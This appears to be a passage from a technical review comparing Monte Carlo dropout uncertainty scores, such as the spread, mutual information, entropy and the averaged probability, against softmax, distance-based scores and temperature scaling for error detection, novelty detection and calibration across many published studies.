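Jaeger and colleagues published the broadest comparison in 2022. They used six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), wildlife photographs from camera traps (iWildCam), photographs sorted into 13 broad categories (BREEDS), and images of lymph-node tissue with or without tumours (CAMELYON). For each one, they trained a convolutional network and fine-tuned a vision transformer, a newer type of network, that had been pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet.

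Jaeger and colleagues prefer to measure the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among the predictions kept, averaged over every share a user might keep. The table gives this as errors per 1,000 predictions kept, so lower is better. The third column shows whether the network behind the softmax score was also trained with dropout. The researchers chose the version, with or without dropout, that did better on validation data.

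| Test set | Network | Softmax network trained with dropout? | Softmax score | Averaged top probability | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Convolutional | No | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| BREEDS | Convolutional | No | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.19 |
| CAMELYON | Convolutional | Yes | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | No | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | Yes | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.71 |
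| SVHN | Convolutional | Yes | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.91 |
| iWildCam | Transformer | No | 86.1 | 113 | 112 |
| BREEDS | Transformer | No | 1.89 | 1.54 | 1.55 |
| CAMELYON | Transformer | No | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | Transformer | Yes | 14.2 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformer | No | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| SVHN | Transformer | No | 4.02 | 3.70 | 3.72 |

The averaged top probability beat the softmax score in 11 of the 12 rows. The exception was the transformer on iWildCam, where the dropout version was less accurate, at 68.0% against 72.8%. Mutual information beat the softmax score in seven rows, tied in one and lost in four. It beat the averaged top probability only in the iWildCam transformer row, by 112 to 113.

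This is consistent with the paper's main finding that no method from the literature beat a simple softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, because Jaeger and colleagues count the averaged top probability as one of those baselines. Their result is evidence against more elaborate scores, including mutual information, and slightly favors averaging.

How good the averaged score looks depends on which rows one trusts. In eight of them, the softmax score came from a network trained without dropout, so the comparison reflects differences in training as well as in the score. In the other four, averaging still improved the AUROC for errors. Besides the slight gain on CIFAR-10 already mentioned, the AUROC rose from 0.892 to 0.906 on CAMELYON, from 0.929 to 0.930 on SVHN, and from 0.903 to 0.912 for the transformer on CIFAR-100. These are small gains for 50 passes, although on CAMELYON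 the area under the risk–coverage curve fell by almost a third. Part of that drop came from higher accuracy, which averaging raised from 94.0% to 95.2%.

Jaeger and colleagues didn't test the variance of the probabilities. The closest measure in their results is mutual information, which reflects how much the passes disagree. They also tested the average entropy of the single passes, which reflects the uncertainty within each pass. On familiar images, average entropy was better than mutual information in nine of the 12 rows and equal in one. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-100, it left 72.5 errors per 1,000, against 76.9 for mutual information.

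### Variable stars, with the spread scored separately

More recently, Cádiz-Leyton, Cabrera-Vives and colleagues (2024) did test the spread in *Uncertainty estimation for time series classification*. They used a transformer to sort variable stars into types from their light curves, which record brightness over time. The transformer had already learned from about 1.5 million light curves, and they trained it further on just 500 labelled examples per class from each of three sky surveys, MACHO, ATLAS and OGLE-III. They kept dropout on in every layer at a rate of 0.1, following a method Shelmanov and colleagues used for language models in 2021. They ran each light curve through the network 10 times and repeated the training ten times.

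Cádiz-Leyton and colleagues computed the averaged top probability, the spread (averaged over classes) and mutual information from the same passes. Their baseline was a deep ensemble of ten networks. The results are easy to misread, because the paper gives the dropout scores as changes from the ensemble. For OGLE-III it lists a change of 0.0 points in AUROC for the averaged top probability and 4.3 for the spread, which makes the spread look like the better score. Adding the changes back to the baseline gives a different picture:

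| Survey | Method | Averaged top probability | Spread | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACHO | Deep ensemble | 0.756 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| MACHO | Dropout | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.718 |
| ATLAS | Deep ensemble | 0.859 | 0.820 | 0.808 |
| ATLAS | Dropout | 0.861 | 0.835 | 0.826 |
| OGLE-III | Deep ensemble | 0.822 | 0.734 | 0.741 |
| OGLE-III | Dropout | 0.822 | 0.777 | 0.783 |

Dropout's spread found errors better than the ensemble's spread, but on all three surveys it did worse than the averaged top probability from the same passes, by 0.031, 0.026 and 0.045. The study also includes two methods that change how the transformer's attention works, one of them combined with dropout. For both methods, the averaged top probability did better than the spread on all three surveys, although in one case only by 0.001.

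This is the most direct evidence about the spread on familiar data, because the scores share the same networks, passes and mistakes, and differ only in how they turn the passes into a number. The study has no softmax score from a single ordinary pass, so it can't show whether ten passes worked better than one. The test sets were also small, with 400 to 1,000 stars, and the dropout networks were wrong about 21 to 32% of the time. A more accurate classifier might give a different gap.

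### When a missed disease matters more than a false alarm

Except for the disease AUC, the measures so far count all errors equally. Toure and Stephens looked at the errors a doctor would worry about most. They pooled 39,970 retina photographs from three collections and sorted them into four grades, the upper two of which need treatment. Their main measure is the miss rate, which is the share of photographs needing treatment that the classifier places in one of the two lower grades, counting only the photographs left to the classifier.

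The study compared two networks of the same basic design. One was an ordinary network with dropout only before the last layer, at a rate of 0.3, and the other was a variational network that learned a distribution over its weights throughout. Each ran 30 passes per scan. The table shows the miss rate averaged over all shares of scans kept, and the overall accuracy when the classifier keeps 80% of scans.

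| Score used for referral | Dropout: average miss rate | Dropout: accuracy at 80% kept | Variational: average miss rate | Variational: accuracy at 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.249 | 0.871 | 0.604 | 0.842 |
| Averaged top probability | 0.268 | 0.874 | 0.639 | 0.846 |
| Spread, summed over classes | 0.364 | 0.870 | 0.457 | 0.840 |
| Mutual information | 0.425 | 0.864 | 0.436 | 0.838 |

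Under dropout, the classifier missed fewer cases when referrals were based on either measure of total uncertainty than on either measure of disagreement. When it kept 80% of the scans and referred the rest, it missed 29% of the kept scans that needed treatment with referrals based on entropy, 41% with the spread and 46% with mutual information. The difference barely affects accuracy, because about 70% of the scans show no retinopathy.

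The order reverses with the variational network, where mutual information and the spread had much lower miss rates than entropy and the averaged top probability. So disagreement between passes can help find missed disease, depending on where the disagreement comes from. Toure and Stephens attribute the difference to dropout's coarser samples, which they think understate the uncertainty about rare classes. The position of the dropout may matter too, because dropout applied only before the last layer cannot reveal uncertainty about the earlier layers.

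The variational results also show that referral can increase the share of diseased scans a network misses. The error counts imply that this network missed about 37% of the scans needing treatment when it referred none. Referring the 20% of scans with the lowest averaged top probability raised the miss rate among the remaining scans to 44%. This sent the doctor many diseased scans that the network would have classified correctly but with low confidence, while the confident misses were not referred. The averaged top probability still gave the highest overall accuracy with both networks, as expected from Chow's rule, which assumes that all errors are equally bad.

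One score built partly from variances did well under dropout. It is large when probability moves back and forth between a safe grade and a grade that needs treatment from one pass to the next. Its average miss rate was 0.197, the lowest of the ten scores that Toure and Stephens tried, though it did slightly worse than entropy when 80% of predictions were kept (32% against 29%). The passes therefore contained useful information about missed disease that the plain spread, summed over all classes, did not reveal. Using this score requires deciding in advance which confusions are dangerous.

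### What is left for the spread once the passes are averaged

Averaging dropout passes can improve a network's predictions even if its uncertainty is never used. In 2019, *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reported that averaging improved the diagnostic performance of three standard networks by 1.39%, 1.92% and 2.24%. The network that gained most improved most on basal cell carcinoma and did not improve significantly on melanoma. Averaging doesn't always improve accuracy, however. The transformer that Jaeger and colleagues trained with dropout on CIFAR-100 classified 91.6% of images correctly with one ordinary pass and 90.9% with the average, although the average ranked its errors better.

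The spread is clearly better than chance at finding errors. Its AUROC for errors was between 0.73 and 0.84 on the three star surveys, and it caught about twice as many errors as random referral in the Kaggle scans. But it did worse than the averaged top probability on all three surveys, and worse than both entropy and the averaged top probability in the 2026 retinopathy comparison under dropout. I would therefore not use it as the only score for finding errors on familiar data when the same passes also provide the average.

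The spread could still be useful as a second score alongside the average probability. In one example scan from Leibig and colleagues, the average probability of disease was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the network correctly called the scan healthy. In another, the average was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and the network wrongly called the scan diseased. The averages imply a 36% chance of error for the correct answer and 32% for the wrong one, so they make the correct answer look slightly more doubtful, even though the standard deviation is nearly twice as large for the wrong answer.

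Two hand-picked scans are weak evidence. Leibig and colleagues also plotted the spread against the ordinary softmax output for the whole test set and found that one does not determine the other, especially among scans with a low probability of disease. To be useful, though, the spread would also need to be larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same averaged probability. The small gain in the X-ray study by Hauke and colleagues suggests that there is some such signal beyond one ordinary pass, but I suspect averaging already captures a good part of it.

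## Does the spread rise on inputs unlike the training data?

Dropout passes often disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, but the difference can be too small to rely on. How well any score detects unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the test uses. Researchers have rarely tested the spread itself for this purpose, and most use predictive entropy or mutual information instead.

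An ordinary classifier has no way to label an input "none of these". *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification* (Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an insurer whose software handles incoming mail. When a customer asks to insure a hobby drone, a new kind of request, the software replies with a proposal for car insurance.

### Why this differs from finding errors

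When an object belongs to a class the classifier wasn't trained on, every label it can give is wrong. To detect unknown classes, the score has to separate these objects from all familiar inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 should therefore get a high score in error detection but a low one in this task. Predictive entropy is high for such a digit even when every pass splits the probability between 1 and 7 in the same way, while the spread and mutual information are low. In theory, then, measures of disagreement should have an advantage in detecting unknown classes that they lack in error detection.

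Monte Carlo dropout can flag an input unlike the training data only if its passes disagree on that input, and nothing in the training loss makes them disagree. If a digit classifier is given a photograph of a shoe, all the passes may classify it as a 2, because features that help recognise a 2 can also respond to the outline of a shoe.

In regression networks, the spread often stayed flat in gaps between the data, and in a classifier it can even fall to zero far from the data. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, explain that a classifier divides the input space into regions, some of which have no outer edge. The region for "cat" continues beyond the last cat in the training data, and the network can be very confident there. Combining several predictions widens the uncertain strip along the boundary between classes, but the combined prediction often remains confident far from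 the data. The spread can therefore be larger at a boundary that runs through the training data than on inputs far outside it.

### How the choice of foreign inputs changes the result

Researchers test a score by running a trained classifier on familiar test inputs and on a foreign set, then computing the score's AUROC for telling the two apart. The foreign set can come from another dataset or be a class left out of the training data.

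The AUROC depends on the mix of foreign inputs because it is an average over them. Suppose a score detects random noise with an AUROC of 0.99 and unknown animals with an AUROC of 0.60. With the same classifier and score, a foreign set with equal numbers of both gives about 0.80, while one that is 90% noise gives 0.95.

The choice of test set can also change which score looks best. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports results for a CIFAR-100 classifier on six foreign datasets. The softmax score had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.79 on all of them. A score based on the distance to nearby training images reached about 0.91 on handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. On CIFAR-10 images, which look much more like the training data, the distance score reached only 0.74, while the softmax score reached 0.78.

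Difficulty also depends on the classifier. ImageNet-O is a collection of photographs unlike the training data, chosen because they were difficult for one network, ResNet-50. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 525 networks on that collection, and ResNet-50 did worst. A low score on ImageNet-O may therefore be due more to how the photographs were chosen than to the network.

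### ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 unknown classes

To avoid this bias, Galil and colleagues graded the difficulty of unknown classes separately for each network. All the networks classify photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. The unknown classes came from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection. They removed any class that overlapped with a known one, such as "bear", which includes the known class "brown bear". For each remaining class, they used 150 images to measure difficulty and 50 others for the test.

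A class counts as difficult if the network is, on average, very confident about its images. Galil and colleagues sorted the classes by this average and chose 11 groups of 1,000, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10). Detection worsened as the level rose and was close to guessing at level 10. One of the hardest classes was the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, a known class. Every network in the study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

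The study ran Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes and scored each input by the entropy of the averaged probabilities. This score detected unknown classes better than the softmax score did, but the gain shrank as the classes became harder.

Unlike the softmax score, the dropout score averages 30 passes and uses entropy instead of the highest probability. To separate these effects, Galil and colleagues compared dropout with the entropy of one ordinary pass. Dropout was only slightly better at most levels, although a few networks did much better or much worse with it. Much of dropout's apparent benefit therefore came from using entropy, which needs no extra passes.

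Entropy may help because it takes all 1,000 probabilities into account. Suppose a network gives two similar dog breeds a probability of 0.5 each for one photograph, and for another gives one class 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over 50 others. Both photographs have a softmax score of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 2.65. The scattered probabilities seem more typical of an unknown object, while the even split could easily come from a familiar dog.

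The researchers did not test the spread or mutual information, so their results do not show whether disagreement between passes helps. They also graded the unknown classes separately for each score, so level 5 for dropout can contain different classes from level 5 for softmax. The gain at a given level is therefore not quite what a user would see on one fixed set of photographs from unknown classes.

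### Confident predictions on nonsense digits

Smith and Gal looked at disagreement directly by mapping where a dropout network trained on MNIST digits is uncertain. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that here compressed each image into two numbers and could turn any such pair back into an image. Each pair is a point on a flat map, so Smith and Gal could also test the classifier on images generated from parts of the map that contain no training digits.

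Close to the data, the scores mostly matched the theory. Images between two clusters of digits, which were ambiguous but still looked like digits, had high predictive entropy and low mutual information.

Blends of two digits showed the same contrast. Mixing the pixels of a 1 and a 7 gives something like a double exposure, which resembles no training image, while mixing their positions on the map gives a plausible digit that could be either. Over 3,000 blends from random digits of different classes, mutual information distinguished the double exposures from the plausible digits, but entropy did not. This is good evidence that disagreement can contain information about unfamiliarity that entropy lacks.

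Further from the data, the map had regions where the images were essentially nonsense but the classifier was confident, including one image it labelled a 2. Predictive entropy is low in these regions, and mutual information can never exceed it, so mutual information cannot help there. In other large regions far from the data, entropy was high but mutual information was low, so only entropy would have given a warning.

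Smith and Gal suspect that a single dropout network explores only the area around one solution. When they combined the passes of several dropout networks with different random starts, some of the holes filled in. They judged this by eye, so the comparison does not measure how many more foreign images a user would catch. In a separate test on photographs altered to fool a classifier, mutual information was a better warning sign than entropy but still far from reliable.

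### Leaving out a news topic

The text study by Van Landeghem and colleagues includes a rare test of the variance of the class probabilities. They trained classifiers on tweets, film reviews and Reuters news reports, leaving one class out of each. The missing classes were neutral tweets, reviews rated 5 out of 10, and news about company acquisitions. The dropout rate was 0.5, and each text went through the network 10 times.

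They measured the correlation between each score and whether a text belonged to the missing class. The signs in the table are set so that a positive number means more doubt about texts from that class.

| Score | Tweets | Film reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus softmax score, one pass | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Entropy, one pass | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Predictive entropy, 10 passes | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
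| Spread, 10 passes | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The spread performed worst of all the scores on all three datasets, and entropy from one ordinary pass was at least as good as entropy from 10 dropout passes. All the scores did poorly on tweets and reviews, where the class missing from training lies between two known ones. A review rated 5 probably looks much like one rated 4 or 6, so it is hard to detect as unfamiliar.

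The zero for news needs some caution. Van Landeghem and colleagues also trained a version of the network that estimates the noise in its own logits, and its spread had a correlation of 0.46 with the missing topic, still below the 0.61 for its predictive entropy. The average spread in this version was less than 1% of that in the original (0.0003 against 0.052). That difference is surprisingly large for two networks with the same dropout rate, so the study may not have computed the spread in the same way for both.

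*PRISM-AMC* (2026) also left out one class at a time, using a classifier that identifies a radio signal's modulation, the way a transmitter encodes information in a radio wave. Over eleven experiments, mutual information from dropout detected the missing class with an average AUROC of 0.696. For some missing classes, the average uncertainty was not clearly higher than for the known ones.

### Patients from outside the training population

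In medicine, unfamiliar inputs often do have a right answer among the classes. Ulmer and colleagues used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to train networks to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They used 21,139 stays at a hospital in Boston and 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. For dropout, they tested the standard deviation across passes, mutual information and predictive entropy.

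To imitate corrupted records, researchers in one experiment multiplied one randomly chosen input feature out of 588 by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this for 100 features. Larger factors should be easier to detect, but for dropout and most of the other methods the AUROC fell as the factor grew. It dropped well below 0.5, which means the networks were more confident about the corrupted records than about the real ones.

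Regions without an outer edge can explain this. If a feature normally adds 0.2 to the logit for death and the network responds roughly in proportion, multiplying the feature by 1,000 adds about 200. Switching off some units might change that to 150 or 250, but the probability of death stays practically 1.

In another experiment, the researchers left whole groups of patients out of training, such as women, Black patients, emergency admissions or people with epilepsy. No method reliably detected any of the left-out groups except newborns in the Boston data. Newborns differed significantly from the training patients in 70% of the features, more than any other group.

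Finally, the researchers tested networks trained on one data collection with patients from the other, treating those patients as foreign. Plots showed almost no overlap between the two collections. Dropout did slightly better than usual when the Boston networks were given patients from the other hospitals, but not when the collections were swapped. Two simple models of how the data are distributed did best in both tests, although they had also done poorly on most of the patient groups.

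Failing to detect an unfamiliar group does not always cause harm. When the dropout networks moved to the other collection, they ranked patients by risk of death with an AUC of 0.87 in both directions, as good as on their own test data. But networks trained without emergency admissions had AUCs of only about 0.71 to 0.74 on that group, and their uncertainty barely distinguished it from familiar patients. Ulmer and colleagues are right to warn that a network can do worse on a new group without its uncertainty showing it. However, emergency patients made up 87% of the full training set, so part of the decline in this example probably came from having far less training data rather than from the group being unfamiliar.

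### Measuring the distance from the training data

An obvious alternative is to measure how far an input lies from the training data. Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to whether two photographs look alike, so researchers usually compare features, the numbers in one of the network's later layers. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input's features to those of a nearby training example. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features normally vary. For an input with features $z$, it is

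$$\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes. A deviation in a direction where the training features hardly vary counts for more than an equally large one in a direction where they vary a lot.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared these scores with dropout on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The dropout network used a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer and made 20 passes. The test sets unlike the training data were images of house numbers, 50 unrelated classes from CIFAR-100, and random noise. The table gives the AUROC.

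| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.905 |
| Deep ensemble, spread | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 |

Mutual information beat the softmax score on two of the three sets, but by less than 0.02. The dropout network was also more accurate on CIFAR-10 (93.0%) than the ordinary network used for the softmax and distance scores (87.1%). In the ImageNet study, more accurate networks tended to detect unknown classes better, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Dropout's small advantage may therefore come from a better classifier, and the nearest-neighbour score might also have improved with a more accurate network.

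The Mahalanobis score did badly here, but Ray obtained much better results by combining a similar distance with other scores. The method scales features from two layers to the same length, combines them and measures the distance in the combined features. A small network then combines this distance with predictive entropy and the similarity to the class averages. That network was trained on house numbers and noise, so the fairest test is the CIFAR-100 classes, where the method scored 0.908 and mutual information scored 0.839. Accuracy cannot explain the difference, because Ray's classifier was 93.1% accurate, almost the same as the dropout network.

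Dropout sometimes detects unfamiliar inputs better than distance-based methods do. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise movements from electrical signals on the scalp. Each network learned three classes, each a kind of movement or rest, and the test added a fourth class. Dropout with 50 passes, scored by predictive entropy, was the best of seven methods overall. The table gives the median AUROC for each dataset.

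| Dataset | Softmax score | Dropout, predictive entropy | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Schirrmeister2017 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Stieger2021 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

With only three known classes, the highest probability and the entropy usually give similar rankings. The entropy formula is therefore unlikely to explain the rise from 0.55 to 0.74, and averaging the passes probably explains much of it. On ImageNet, by contrast, dropout added little to plain entropy. An AUROC of 0.74 still leaves about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Mulder and colleagues attribute the generally weak results to noisy brain signals, which make the networks uncertain about familiar movements too. Mutual information might reduce that problem, but they did not test it.

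The ranking changed again in *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2026), which tested a network for recognising human actions on recordings from a gym. Dropout was clearly worse at telling the gym recordings from familiar ones than the ordinary softmax score it was supposed to improve on. The AUROC was 0.943 for the softmax score, 0.902 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.811 for the entropy of 20 dropout passes.

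Distance can also be part of the classifier itself. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained networks to sort galaxies into nine shapes. Their foreign set had 15,006 galaxies, including 5,756 mergers and 4,098 irregular galaxies. In two of their three set-ups, the network learns a typical point, or prototype, for each class and computes the probabilities from the distances to these points. If $d_k$ is the distance from a galaxy's features to the prototype of class $k$, then

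$$p_k = \frac{e^{-d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

This limits how confident the network can be far from the data. If two prototypes are 3 units apart, a galaxy's distances to them can differ by at most 3, however far away it is. With only those two classes, the highest possible probability is 0.95, whereas an ordinary network has no such limit. The distance to the nearest prototype is also a separate measure of novelty.

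With this change, the network rejected nearly 90% more of the foreign galaxies than the ordinary network did, at a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar ones. Adding dropout with 50 passes preserved the separation between familiar and foreign galaxies, but the improvement had come from the distances. Prakash and colleagues did not test dropout on the ordinary network, so their results cannot show whether disagreement between passes alone would have detected the mergers.

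## Do the averaged probabilities match the real error rates?

The averaged probabilities sometimes match the real error rates. Averaging the dropout passes usually makes a classifier less confident, which brings its probabilities closer to the real error rates if it was overconfident but further from them if it was underconfident. On familiar data, rescaling the logits by a single number has often worked better. Neither method keeps the probabilities accurate when the inputs shift, for example because of blur or noise.

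Calibration matters when someone has to act on the probability itself. A clinic that accepts a 5% risk of error needs to know which answers fall within that limit, and a ranking from most to least doubtful does not show this.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

To measure calibration, researchers run a classifier on labelled test examples and group its predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability it gives the chosen class. For Monte Carlo dropout, this probability is averaged over the dropout passes. They then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

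The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose a classifier gives 600 answers with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives 400 answers with 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03.

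The figure of 0.03 does not show that all the miscalibration is overconfidence in the most confident answers. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) also reports a signed version, which leaves out the absolute value to show the direction. It is −0.03 in this example, which indicates overconfidence, while a positive value would indicate underconfidence.

### How the bins change the result

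Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.91, all of them right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.99, of which 90 are right. With ten bins of equal width, all 200 answers fall into the top bin. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.09.

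Narrow bins have the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has only ten answers in a bin, all with a confidence of 0.9, the bin's accuracy will differ from 0.9 by about 0.07 on average by chance. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about 0.008. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that these chance differences make the binned error positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that the error falls as the test set grows, so values from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

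Most of a confident network's predictions also fall into the last few bins. Giving every bin the same number of predictions lowers the bias, according to research summarised in *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025).

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that, even without bins, the ECE can jump when the predictions barely change. Suppose half of a set of photographs show cats and the other half show dogs. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 every time has a calibration error of zero. If it instead gives "cat" a probability of 0.499 for every cat and 0.501 for every dog, the error is about 0.5, because all the photographs at 0.499 show cats and none at 0.501 do. A difference of 0.01 in ECE between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated, unless the test set is large and the result holds for several choices of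 bins.

### Measures that also reward informative probabilities

A useless classifier can have a perfect ECE. For example, if 75% of scans are healthy, it can ignore the scan and always give "healthy" a probability of 0.75. The Brier score and the log-likelihood avoid this problem because they reward predictions for being informative as well as calibrated.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer:

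$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{k}(p_{nk}-y_{nk})^2$$

where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. Some papers also divide by the number of classes. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Papers usually reverse its sign, so that lower is better for both measures.

The table compares the useless classifier with one that gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and is right 90% of the time, whether it answers "healthy" or "diseased".

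| Classifier | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.75 for "healthy" | 0 | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 for every answer, 90% right | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.35 |

The overconfident classifier is clearly better, but it ranks second by ECE alone. The Brier score is the miscalibration, minus how far the predictions separate the classes, plus a constant that depends only on the class frequencies. For the overconfident classifier, this is 0.005 − 0.195 + 0.375 = 0.185. For the useless classifier, the first two terms are zero.

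The log-likelihood penalizes confident errors more severely than the Brier score does. If a two-class network lowers the probability of the true class from 0.01 to 0.0001, the negative log-likelihood doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while the Brier score rises only from 1.96 to 2.00.

### A spread of 0.04 is not a 4% error rate

None of these measures applies to the variance. Suppose half the dropout passes give "cat" a probability of 0.5 and half give 0.9. The variance is 0.04, and the average of 0.7 implies a 30% chance of error. If half the passes give 0.3 and half give 0.7, the variance is still 0.04, but the average of 0.5 implies a 50% chance of error. The standard deviation is 0.2 in both cases, which matches neither error rate.

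A user needs labelled examples to turn a spread into an error rate. If 12% of the validation predictions with spreads between 0.03 and 0.05 were wrong, 12% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of error for a new input of a familiar kind with a spread of 0.04. Each network needs its own conversion because the dropout rate affects the size of the spread. Running more passes doesn't remove this need. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used the mean and standard deviation of 200 passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500.

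Some researchers use disagreement directly as a confidence score. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) applied this to language models answering mathematics questions. The score often had a lower calibration error than one obtained by asking the model whether its own answer was true, but the researchers had to choose a dropout rate for each combination of model and dataset, which serves the same purpose as the conversion table.

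### Rescaling the logits with one number

The usual way to repair overconfident probabilities is temperature scaling. It divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.67 at a temperature of 1, 0.51 at 2 and 0.87 at 0.5. The user picks the temperature that gives the best log-likelihood on held-out labelled examples.

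Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference*, extended this to dropout by rescaling the logits $z_t$ of each pass before averaging. With a temperature $\theta$ and $T$ passes, the probabilities are

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{softmax}(z_t/\theta)$$

Temperature scaling never changes the class chosen from a single pass. Laves and colleagues say the same of their version, which averages several passes, but it can occasionally change the class. Suppose three passes have logit differences of 6, −2 and −2 in favour of "cat" over "dog". The average probability of "cat" is 0.41, so the answer is "dog". At a temperature of 4, the average is 0.52 and the answer is "cat".

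Rescaling also changes the variance. If two passes give logit differences of 2 and 4, the variance of their probabilities is 0.0026, and it rises to 0.0056 at a temperature of 2. The network and its dropout masks are the same in both cases, which is another reason not to interpret the variance as an error rate.

The experiments used 25 passes, with the temperature fitted on 5,000 held-out images. They used Gaussian dropout at a rate of 0.2 instead of ordinary dropout. Gaussian dropout adds normally distributed noise with about the same mean and variance as ordinary dropout. The table gives the ECE of two networks on CIFAR-100.

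| Network | Probabilities | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | One ordinary pass | 0.208 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-101 | Average of 25 passes | 0.195 | 0.017 |
| DenseNet-169 | One ordinary pass | 0.341 | 0.034 |
| DenseNet-169 | Average of 25 passes | 0.315 | 0.019 |

Averaging removed less than a tenth of the miscalibration, while a single temperature removed about nine tenths of it. Combining the two worked best for both networks. A more flexible correction, which transforms the logits with a small extra network, fitted the 5,000 images perfectly but raised the ECE of the averaged probabilities to 0.32 and 0.48 on the test images.

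Averaging reduces overconfidence because a pass that gives the predicted class a low probability can lower an otherwise high average, as in the earlier example of two photographs with the same softmax score. It works somewhat like a temperature above 1 that has more effect on inputs where the passes disagree. But nobody has fitted the strength of this effect to the observed error rate, so there is no reason to expect the averaged probabilities to match it.

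### Treating entropy as an error rate

Laves and colleagues also proposed a calibration measure for uncertainty, the expected uncertainty calibration error (UCE). It starts from the predictive entropy, divided by its largest possible value, so that the result is between 0 and 1. It then compares this normalised entropy with the error rate in each bin:

$$\text{UCE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{error rate}_b - \text{normalised entropy}_b\big|$$

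A UCE of zero means that 20% of the predictions with a normalised entropy of 0.2 are wrong, a condition that correct probabilities need not meet. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 has a normalised entropy of 0.47. If 90% of such answers are right, the confidence matches the accuracy exactly, but the UCE is 0.37. The mismatch also depends on the number of classes. With 100 classes, the normalised entropy of an answer with a confidence of 0.9 is 0.07 if one other class gets the rest of the probability and 0.17 if the rest is spread evenly.

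Laves and colleagues published their paper with the reviews from a conference that rejected it. One reviewer objected that nothing connects normalised entropy to the error rate. Laves and colleagues replied with the example of a two-class problem in which the model always outputs 0.5, which gives an ECE of 0 and a UCE of 0.5. They see this as an advantage of UCE, because it penalises an uninformative model. However, the Brier score also penalises such a model, without penalising correct probabilities.

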